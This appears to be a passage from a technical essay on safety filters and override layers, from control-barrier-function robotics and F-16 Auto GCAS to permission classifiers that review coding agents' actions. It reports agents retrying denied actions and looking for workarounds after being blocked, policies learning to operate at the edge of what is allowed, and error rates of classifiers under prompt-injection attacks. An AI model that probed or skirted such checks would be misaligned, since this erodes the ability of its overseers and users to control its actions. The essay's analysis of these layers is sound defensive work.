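A policy can end up exploiting the designer's errors just by looking for the highest reward, without knowing about the errors or intending to exploit them. This happens because there seems to be more to gain where the designer drew the allowed set too wide. The same effect makes the winner of an auction likely to have overvalued the prize.

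The margin in the table grows slowly because the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Forgetting a whole category of tool is a different kind of error, and no modest margin will cover it. When the errors are statistical, the designer can allow for the search in advance, as Baheri and Wei do in their layer for software agents, where the confidence sets have to hold for every state and action at once.

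### When the edge is a good place to work

If the allowed set is exact, working at its edge is safe, and keeping the policy away from the edge only lowers performance. Oh and colleagues' theorem covers this case and is the strongest reason to prefer the least restrictive layer.

Engineers sometimes steer a system to the edge on purpose. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) analyses controllers that do this without overshooting. In the example of the machine whose distance *x* to the edge changes at the commanded speed *u*, the filter requires *u* ≥ −α*x*. A policy that commands *u* = −α₀*x*, with α₀ no larger than α, always meets this condition, so the filter never intervenes. The distance shrinks as *e*^(−α₀*t*), so the machine approaches the edge without crossing it. With a disturbance, Krstic's controllers still bring the system to a band around the edge, whose width depends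 on the size of the disturbance.

Programs that estimate unknown quantities have operated at the edge of an allowed range since the 1980s. An engineer who knows that a quantity must lie within a range restricts the estimate to that range. If the data would move the estimate outside the range, it moves along the boundary instead. This does no harm, because the engineer chose the range and knows exactly where it ends.

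Even when the safe set is exact, some parts of its edge are more dangerous than others. A car parked at a wall is at the edge and can stay there without doing anything. A car 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is also at the edge, but its only safe option is to brake fully for four seconds, and it will crash if the brakes weaken during that time. A policy that stays in states with many safe actions can survive a fault that would be fatal in a state with only one.

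### Getting stuck at the edge

A filter can also hold a system at the edge of what is allowed, away from the system's goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, by Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, describes a robot that must reach (0, 0) while avoiding a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3).

In a simplified version, the robot moves at the velocity the filter allows. At position (*x*, *y*), the policy commands a velocity of −*kx* sideways and −*y* vertically, where *k* sets how strongly it corrects sideways errors. Without a filter, the robot reaches the goal from anywhere, though sometimes by driving through the obstacle. At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the command points straight down into it. The smallest safe change to that command is to stop, so the robot halts 4.5 units from its goal.

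What happens after a small nudge depends on *k*. When the robot is on the edge of the obstacle, at an angle θ from the top, it slides away from the top at a speed of

sin θ · (3 + 1.5(1 − *k*) cos θ).

With *k* = 1, this is always positive, so the robot slides round the obstacle and reaches the goal. With *k* = 6, it is negative for every angle below about 66 degrees, and the robot slides back to the top. The top is a stable resting point whenever *k* is greater than 3. In Reis and colleagues' simulations, which used a ratio of 6 and a filter that also takes the goal into account, even a robot that started well clear of the obstacle, at (4, 4), got stuck on it.

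*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens in general. If a policy would reach its goal without the filter, a filter that makes the smallest change to its commands can add resting points only on the edge of the allowed set. At these points, the filter's correction exactly cancels the motion the policy would have produced. Changing α or describing the same set with a different *h* does not move them, so slowing the approach to the edge does not solve the problem.

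On a flat surface with a single obstacle of limited size, the number of added resting points is odd, and the unstable ones outnumber the stable ones by one. The robot with *k* = 6 has three: a stable one at the top and two unstable ones, 66 degrees to either side. With *k* = 1 it has only the top, which is unstable. The designer can't remove this last point, but it does little harm because the slightest disturbance dislodges the robot. In three dimensions, the filtered system can also circle the obstacle forever, as in an example from Mestres and colleagues.

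A system with several limits can get stuck on more than one of them at once. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) proves that a resting point created by the filter lies on every limit the filter enforces there. Filters that pursue safety and the goal in a single program can also create resting points inside the allowed set. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the resting points for such filters and proposes a modified program.

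A barrier filter, like a shield, has no step that rules out states where the system gets stuck. That is why the robot got stuck, much as the cat and the mouse could never go home.

### Training the resting points away

Reis and colleagues remove the resting point by rotating the goal's pull on the robot as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull never points straight at the obstacle. In their simulations, every robot then reached the goal.

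Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, instead train the policy and the filter together. They simulate the two together from many starting points and penalise distance from the goal during and at the end of each run. After each batch of runs, they adjust the policy, the filter's α and the filter's weights for corrections in different directions. They limit each adjustment so that the policy would still reach its goal without the filter.

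| Setting | Resting points on the edge before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Robot confined to a disc | two, one of them stable | none observed |
| One circular obstacle | one, stable | one, apparently unstable |
| Five oval obstacles in a box | four, three of them stable | only unstable ones |

After training, every simulated run reached the goal without touching an obstacle. In the simplified example, training would only have to bring *k* below 3. This small change to the policy leaves the allowed set as it was, so the override layer stays just as permissive. However, Chen and colleagues tested the method only on simple robots moving in a plane, and a sample of successful runs can't rule out a remaining stable resting point.

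### Variables that grow while the limit holds

A limit usually restricts only some of a system's variables. While the filter holds those at the limit, the others may diverge. Control engineers call a constraint *minimum phase* if the other variables settle while the filter holds the system at the limit, and *nonminimum phase* if they don't.

Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, illustrate this with three variables. The first, *x*₁, must never be negative, and *x*₂ is its rate of change. The third has no limit and follows

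d*x*₃/d*t* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *a*·*x*₃.

When the system rests at the limit, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both zero, so *x*₃ changes at the rate *a*·*x*₃. It decays if *a* = −1 and grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second if *a* = 1.

Without the filter, the controller steadies all three variables for either value of *a*. When *a* = 1 and *x*₃ is positive, it can do so only by making 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ negative. The filter keeps both *x*₁ and 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ at or above zero, so their sum, 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, can't be negative either. No command from the policy can then stop *x*₃ from growing. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter in this case.

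*Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) models a test car whose filter limits the sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, to 2 degrees on one side. Below 12.9 m/s, the filtered car always returns to driving straight. At 30 m/s, starting with no sideslip, it recovers only if its initial turn rate is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter keeps the sideslip within its limit by steering harder and harder, while the turn rate grows without bound. The same model without the filter is stable at every speed.

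The model is linear, so it leaves out the point where real tyres lose grip. Even so, someone who logged only the sideslip angle would see a filter working perfectly while the car spun out of control.

If a runaway variable is dangerous, it belongs in the failure set. The largest safe set then excludes every state from which nothing can bring the variable back. A designer can also add a condition to the filter to steady the variable, provided some command can influence it without breaking the limit. Choi and colleagues tried this on a cart that had to keep a pole within 60 degrees of upright. With an ordinary filter, the pole stayed within the limit but the cart drifted away. A controller designed to steady the cart as well succeeded with a filter setting of 10 but failed with a setting of 2. This setting corresponds to α, so the filter set to 10 was more permissive. It worked better here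 because the pole could respond quickly enough to bring the cart back.

### Correcting by more than the minimum

Krstic shows that a filter making the smallest possible change to the policy's commands is optimal only at each moment. Doubling every correction makes the filter optimal over all future time, for a cost function that rewards both distance from the edge and closeness to the policy's commands. Krstic starts from the filter and then finds a cost function that the filter minimises, so the result is weaker than it sounds.

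Doubling does change where a simple policy ends up. Suppose the policy always commands −1 m/s and α is 2. Once an ordinary filter acts, its correction is 1 − 2*x*, which lets the machine creep all the way to the edge. The doubled filter gives

*u* = −1 + 2(1 − 2*x*) = 1 − 4*x*,

so the machine comes to rest at 0.25 metres.

A policy that has learned how the filter works can still reach the edge. If it commands −2*x* itself, it meets the condition exactly, so the filter doesn't double the command and the machine creeps to the edge as before. Doubling therefore keeps an unskilled policy away from the edge, but it may not stop a policy trained to earn reward there.

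### What AI agents do at their limits

Little direct evidence exists on whether AI agents work at the edge of what they are allowed to do, and it is mixed.

Some agents keep trying after they are blocked. The agents that Sankar and colleagues tested often retried denied actions when they got no explanation. With explanations, Qwen3.8-27B met the missing requirement and then carried out the action 10 times, compared with 3 without them, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B did so 13 times, compared with 8. Anthropic's incident log also includes agents that looked for a workaround after being blocked.

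Other agents stop earlier than they have to. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) asked agents to check free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access, although their credentials worked. Claude Code agents treated the notice as more authoritative than a prompt claiming that the owner had authorised the task, and declined to continue. They gave up little by stopping, so the result is weak evidence about what they would do if more depended on finishing.

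None of this work measured how close the agents' permitted actions came to a limit. A retry may just mean that the agent forgot a requirement, and an agent that has learned exactly what its layer permits can work at the edge without ever being refused. For now, the main reason to expect capable agents to do this is the argument from optimisation.

Designers already build layers for agents that try other routes. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), an agent whose tool has failed may retry, switch tools or build a new workflow. The layer attaches each security requirement to the effect of an action, so a file upload needs a successful scan and valid authorisation whatever route the agent takes. This prevents the agent from avoiding a requirement by changing routes, which a margin would not do. *OSGuard* (2026) gives a reason for each block and limits retries, so an agent cannot keep probing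 the same decision indefinitely.

### Four things to measure

The most direct check is to log *h*, or another measure of distance from the edge, at every step and report how often it falls below a threshold. The threshold should reflect the error in the allowed set. In the speed example, it could be two standard errors. An average can hide brief visits to the edge, so the closest approach in each run is also worth recording, as Singh and colleagues did for their text filters.

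A software agent's distance from failure can't be measured in metres, so a designer can count the fewest actions that would lead from the present state to a failure if the layer were absent, or estimate the chance of harm from that state.

The *override rate* is the share of steps at which the layer changes or refuses the action. It is easy to collect but can be misread, because a policy that always drives at exactly the maximum speed the layer allows has an override rate of zero even though it is always at the edge.

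The *share of unsafe proposals* is the share of proposed actions that would lead to failure if the layer let them through. It is lower than the override rate when the layer is conservative, because such a layer also overrides some safe actions. To measure it, the designer has to test the proposals in a simulator or against a more accurate model than the layer uses.

The operator needs to track all three throughout training. Suppose that over several rounds the share of time the policy spends near the limit rises from 7% to 100%, while the override rate falls from 10% to zero. The policy has learned exactly where the limit is and moved there, but an operator who watched only the override rate would think it was steadily improving.

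To test whether the policy has found mistakes in the allowed set, the designer can measure the true limit again, with fresh data, at places the policy chose and at places chosen at random. In the example with ten roads, the old estimates would be about 1.5 too high on the policy's roads and correct on average on roads chosen at random. The old data can't reveal this, because they contain the errors that led the policy to choose those roads.

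### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the logs show | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Long periods near the edge, few overrides, tasks completed | reward rises up to the limit | if the limit is uncertain, a margin sized for this policy, or a reward that levels off earlier |
| Many overrides and many unsafe proposals | the policy has not learned the limits, or unsafe proposals cost it nothing | training with the layer and a penalty for corrections |
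| Rapid switching between the policy's command and the correction | an abrupt filter | a smoother filter or a penalty for jerky commands |
| The system stops or circles at the edge with its task unfinished | the filter cancels the policy's progress | training the policy and filter together |
| The limit holds while another variable grows | nonminimum-phase constraint | a larger failure set and a condition that steadies the variable, or a different filter |
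| Time near the edge concentrated in a few places where the old estimates were too high | allowed set too wide there | measuring those places again and redrawing the set |

The remedies are not interchangeable. With a wider margin around the obstacle, the robot still gets stuck, but on a larger circle. A penalty for corrections doesn't make a policy slow down if it drives at exactly the permitted speed, because the layer never corrects it.

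Such a policy will stay back from the edge only if its reward includes a penalty for breaking the true limit. If that penalty equals 100 units of speed, and training accounts for the estimate's standard error of 1, the policy's best choice is about 2.7 below the estimate. It would then break the true limit on only about 0.3% of roads, even if the layer added no margin.

However, if another safeguard absorbs the consequences every time the policy breaks the true limit, training never penalizes the policy for the mistake, and its best choice is again to operate at the edge of what is allowed. People may respond to protection in a similar way.

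## Setting and revising the threshold in deployed systems

How people respond to protection affects an override layer's threshold, the level of danger at which it steps in. For a car with known brakes, designers can calculate the threshold from physics. A layer over a coding agent, or over a pilot who may have passed out, must rely on uncertain evidence, so its designer has to weigh needless overrides against missed dangers.

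### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let *p* be the probability that an action will do harm if the layer lets it through. Call the cost of that harm *H* and the cost of a needless override *F*. Letting the action through costs *pH* on average. Overriding it costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, because the override is needless only if the action was harmless. Overriding is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

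*p* > *F*/(*F* + *H*).

If a harm is 99 times as bad as a needless override, the threshold is a 1% probability of harm, so the layer should block even an action that is 98% likely to be harmless. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The formula assumes that an override always prevents the harm. If the fallback works only half the time, the designer should halve *H*, which raises the threshold in the example from 1% to about 2%. *F* also has to include any harm the override causes. If an automatic pull-up crashed one in 1,000 safe aircraft it took over, *F* would be at least *H*/1,000, and the threshold could not be lower than about 0.1%.

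### Why most overrides can be mistakes

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe, and the layer overrides 99% of unsafe actions and 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are unsafe, and the layer overrides 99 of them. It also overrides 999 of the 99,900 safe actions, so only 99 of its 1,098 overrides, or about 9%, are correct.

The layer makes about 10 needless overrides for each correct one, so its overrides are worth making if a missed harm is more than about 10 times as bad as a needless override. An operator who looks only at the ratio may mistake a useful layer for a broken one. The ratio, and therefore the break-even point, changes with how often the policy proposes something unsafe.

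| Unsafe actions | Share of overrides that are right | Overriding pays if a harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 needless override |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10 needless overrides |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 101 needless overrides |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,010 needless overrides |

When a policy improves, *F*/(*F* + *H*) stays the same, but the same alarm becomes weaker evidence of danger, so the layer should require a stronger alarm before it intervenes. If a new policy operates closer to safety limits than the old one did, or if attackers start to target it, unsafe actions become more common and the layer should act on weaker alarms.

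### A layer that waits for better evidence

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is an unusually well-documented example of a designer choosing a threshold. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, gives its design criteria in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
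3. Avoid ground collisions.

Avoiding ground collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it is ranked last partly because a pull-up based on bad data could fly a healthy aircraft into a hillside. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version, explains that the system therefore disables itself if, for example, it can't verify the aircraft's orientation.

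Avoiding interference ranks above avoiding collisions because a needless pull-up may lead a pilot to switch the system off, so *F* is much larger than it looks. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) noted in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots soon learned to tune out excess warnings. According to Suplisson, neither warnings nor better training had produced a statistically significant change in the rate of ground collisions among US fighters in 40 years.

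Auto GCAS limits false alarms by waiting. Suppose that one in 1,000 pilots diving towards the ground has passed out. Several seconds before the last chance to recover, nearly all the conscious pilots may still be diving on purpose, so a pull-up would almost always be a mistake. If only one conscious pilot in 1,000 would keep diving until just before that last chance, about half of the pilots still diving then are unconscious, up from one in 1,000. Waiting does no harm as long as the recovery still works.

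To find out how long the system could wait, the Air Force ran flight tests from January to October 1997. Test pilots triggered an automatic recovery that rolled the wings level and pulled up at 5 g, the same manoeuvre Auto GCAS uses. They started it at lower and lower altitudes for as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety after each run. Suplisson measures the results in "time available", which reaches zero when the manoeuvre can no longer clear the ground. Recoveries that began with more than 1.5 seconds available felt like a nuisance, so the engineers designed Auto GCAS to act only when 1.5 seconds or less remained.

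This leaves very little room for error. The figure is also specific to the F-16 and its pilots, and Suplisson notes that each type of transport or bomber would need its own tests. The same is true of light aircraft. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report for the US aviation regulator, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) warn that pilots of small planes often ignore or disable warning systems that raise too many false alarms. They found in early flight tests that a choice of several escape routes, including turns, may let the system in a small plane wait long enough to avoid false alarms without needing a hard pull-up.

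### Aircraft saved and lost

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, reports that Auto GCAS flew 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in testing that ended in 2010. The Air Force began fitting it to operational F-16s in 2014. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In two cases that Popular Science describes, the system took over from unconscious pilots at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. When a fighter is diving steeply, the last moment to recover can come at a considerable height.

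The FAA VAIL Project reports no ground collisions in more than eight years by F-16s with Auto GCAS. F-16s have still crashed during that time. In April 2018, a pilot in the Air Force's display team stopped making deliberate control inputs after pulling more than 8 g. Air Combat Command's investigation found that a safe recovery was impossible below 2,300 feet. The pilot began pulling back at 406 feet, one second before impact. In December 2020, another F-16 crashed in Michigan after its GPS degraded, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*. Neither crash counts as a danger that Auto GCAS missed without evidence that the aircraft carried the system and that it was switched on.

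The system does not address collisions between aircraft, which AFRL estimates have historically caused the loss of about one F-16 a year. The counts of saves are strong evidence that the system prevents crashes, but they come without a count of needless pull-ups in service. A designer who wanted to change the 1.5-second limit would need both counts.

### Whether people use up the margin

A safety aid can lose some of its benefit if people respond to it by taking more risk. Psychologists call this response *risk compensation*. The best-known evidence comes from a Munich taxi company that fitted part of its fleet in the 1980s with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard.

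Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?*, compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes over three years. Those with the brakes had no fewer accidents. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic. The company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs, and accidents fell.

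Later findings are mixed. Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) filmed taxis on the way to Oslo's airport and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely but drove no faster. Kahane and Dang (2009) analysed US crash records and found that anti-lock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes but reduced non-fatal crashes by 6% for cars. This reduction suggests that drivers don't always offset the whole safety benefit by taking more risks.

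Other aids show little or no compensation. Cohen and Einav (2003) found no significant sign that American seat-belt laws made people drive more dangerously. Only two of the 23 bicycle-helmet studies reviewed by Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) clearly supported risk compensation. Hedlund (2000) offers a plausible explanation in *Risky Business*. People are more likely to compensate if they notice the protection, it affects them, and they have both a reason and the freedom to behave differently. A taxi driver can feel the better brakes and earns more by driving faster, whereas a seat belt doesn't change how a car handles.

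Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a slower version of the problem in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, managers push to cut costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the limit of what is safe. If several safeguards protect against the same accident, breaching one usually has no visible effect, so the breach becomes routine. An accident then happens when somebody else's equally routine shortcut removes the last safeguard. Rasmussen expected people to use up a wider safety margin in the same way, and recommended making the limit visible and teaching people to cope near it. The model fits the history of several disasters, but it doesn't predict how fast a given workplace will drift.

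### What carries over to trained policies

A policy that was trained without the override layer and no longer learns will not offset the added safety margin by taking more risks, the way the taxi drivers did. But an agent that keeps the layer's refusals in memory may adapt to them within a task.

Training a policy with the override layer in place can produce a stronger effect than the one in Munich, because drivers with better brakes still had to worry about getting hurt. For a policy, the closest equivalent of the repair bills is a penalty for breaking the true limit.

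Rasmussen's account applies most directly to the people around the policy. An operator tired of interruptions can widen the layer's permissions a little at a time, and usually nothing bad happens. Developers of coding agents have recorded users doing this.

### Approval fatigue and the ways around it

Until recently, the usual override layer for a coding agent was its user, who had to approve each command. Users of Claude Code approve nearly every request. Anthropic's study found that testers missed most of the dangerous commands and got worse at catching them as a session went on.

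Many users had already loosened the layer themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were extremely broad, allowing, for instance, any Python program to run, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

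OpenAI saw the same pattern among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority let the Codex agent run every command beginning with "python". They argue that frequent approval requests harm security by driving people to settings with no checks. For the same reason, Auto GCAS gives avoiding interference with the pilot priority over preventing collisions.

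Both companies now offer a second model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In Claude Code, reading files and editing those inside the project need no review, while shell commands and most other actions go to a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not its explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also disregards the broadest of the users' rules. In Codex, a reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

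### Published error rates

The error rates of these layers depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes one of the tests in the table, a stress test of Claude Code with 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky its surroundings were.

| Layer | Test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
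| Claude Code | real use at Anthropic | 0.4% | 17% |
| Claude Code | synthetic data leaks | not measured | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | stress test | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| Codex | real requests, synthetic overeager actions | up to 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Codex | synthetic prompt injections | not measured | 0.7% |

The Codex reviewer denied 0.9% of real requests, and some of those denials may have been right. In the stress test, part of the failure came from actions that never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that should have reached it.

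Anthropic reports that in most of the misses in its own test, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Moving the threshold is a poor fix for this kind of mistake, because the classifier is wrong about what the user wanted.

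The threshold rule can show whether Anthropic was right to add its slower second stage, which cut needless blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised missed dangers from 6.6% to 17%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the full pipeline is better unless a missed danger does more harm than about 780 needless blocks. A needless block usually makes the agent retry once. A messy local mistake may well do less harm than 780 retries, but losing a production database could easily do more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which fits this calculation if they review carefully.

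One threshold for every action would be a poor choice. In Claude Code, for example, the classifier should never approve actions in a category called "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users who want such an action have to run it themselves or leave automatic mode.

There is some evidence that the automatic layer does better than users in practice. Among sessions Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

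Tests of the whole agent can also make the layer look more effective than it is, because the underlying model may resist most attacks without it. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, attacked several agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the automatic layer on, but only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off, so the layer had very few attacks left to prevent. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of what a layer can add, because the reviewer cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

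After repeated blocks, both systems stop the agent or bring in the user, and Claude Code ends the process if it is running without a user. OpenAI also lets a user approve a single retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied. The reviewer takes the approval into account but may refuse again. Records of these approvals are useful for revising the threshold, because each one marks a denial that a user thought was wrong.

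### A procedure for changing the threshold

Before moving the threshold, an operator should check whether changing which actions need review, or giving the reviewer more information, would solve the problem. OpenAI advises users who face too many reviews to add narrow permissions for routine work, such as one extra folder or one exact test command, rather than make the reviewer more lenient. More information can reduce missed dangers without a stricter threshold. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, including whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

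If the threshold itself still needs to change, the operator can proceed as follows:

1. Estimate *F* and *H* separately for each kind of action, and calculate *F*/(*F* + *H*). Include in *F* the chance that people will switch the layer off.
2. Log every proposed action with the layer's danger score and its decision, along with the versions of the policy and the layer.
3. Run the new threshold silently beside the old one, and collect the actions on which they disagree.
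4. Have careful reviewers judge a random sample of those actions, using a sandbox where the outcome is unclear.
5. Loosen if the share of dangerous actions in the sample is reliably below *F*/(*F* + *H*), and tighten if it is above.
6. Change one kind of action at a time, and repeat the measurements once the policy and its users have had time to adapt.

Step 3 matters because a new threshold changes the outcome only for actions between the old setting and the new one. Suppose a layer blocks actions with a danger score above 60, and the operator wants to raise that to 70. The operator needs to know how many of the actions scoring between 60 and 70 are dangerous. Actions scoring 10 are nearly all harmless, and including them would make any change look safe.

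The sample also has to be large enough. If the threshold is 1%, the operator needs about 300 reviewed actions, none of them dangerous, to be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. If one of the sampled actions is dangerous, the operator needs about 470. For a threshold of 0.1%, both numbers are ten times larger. An operator who can't review that many actions should leave the layer as it is.

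| Record | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| Reviewers find that nearly all blocks of one kind were needless | loosening for that kind of action, if the sample is large enough |
| The layer allowed a seriously dangerous action | tightening for that kind of action at once, then reviewing a sample |
| Users turn the layer off or write broad exceptions | finding and fixing the most frequent needless blocks |
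| A new model, tool or group of users arrives | returning to a stricter setting until new records exist |
| The policy spends more time near the edge | measuring the limit again, and tightening if it is uncertain |
| No incidents have occurred | no change by itself |

Tightening the threshold needs less evidence than loosening it when the potential harm is serious and a needless block only means one retry. But a stricter setting can lead users to stop using the layer, so it also needs a review date.

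Incident counts mean little without a measure of exposure, such as hours flown. Shapiro recounts that the Air Force once halted Auto GCAS based on accident data. In 2003, the physician and pilot Peter Mapes found that the analysis had left out how many hours each type of aircraft had flown. With those hours included, the data showed that most deaths in fighters came from pilots reacting too late or passing out, the problem Auto GCAS could solve.

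A record with no incidents is weak evidence even about the current setting. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A layer that misses 20% of dangerous actions still has about an 11% chance of stopping all 10, and one that misses 10% has a 35% chance. Some harm may stay hidden for months, for example if an agent leaks a password that nobody has used yet.

The record contains even less information about a looser setting. The layer has been blocking the actions that the operator now wants to permit, so none of them could have caused an incident.
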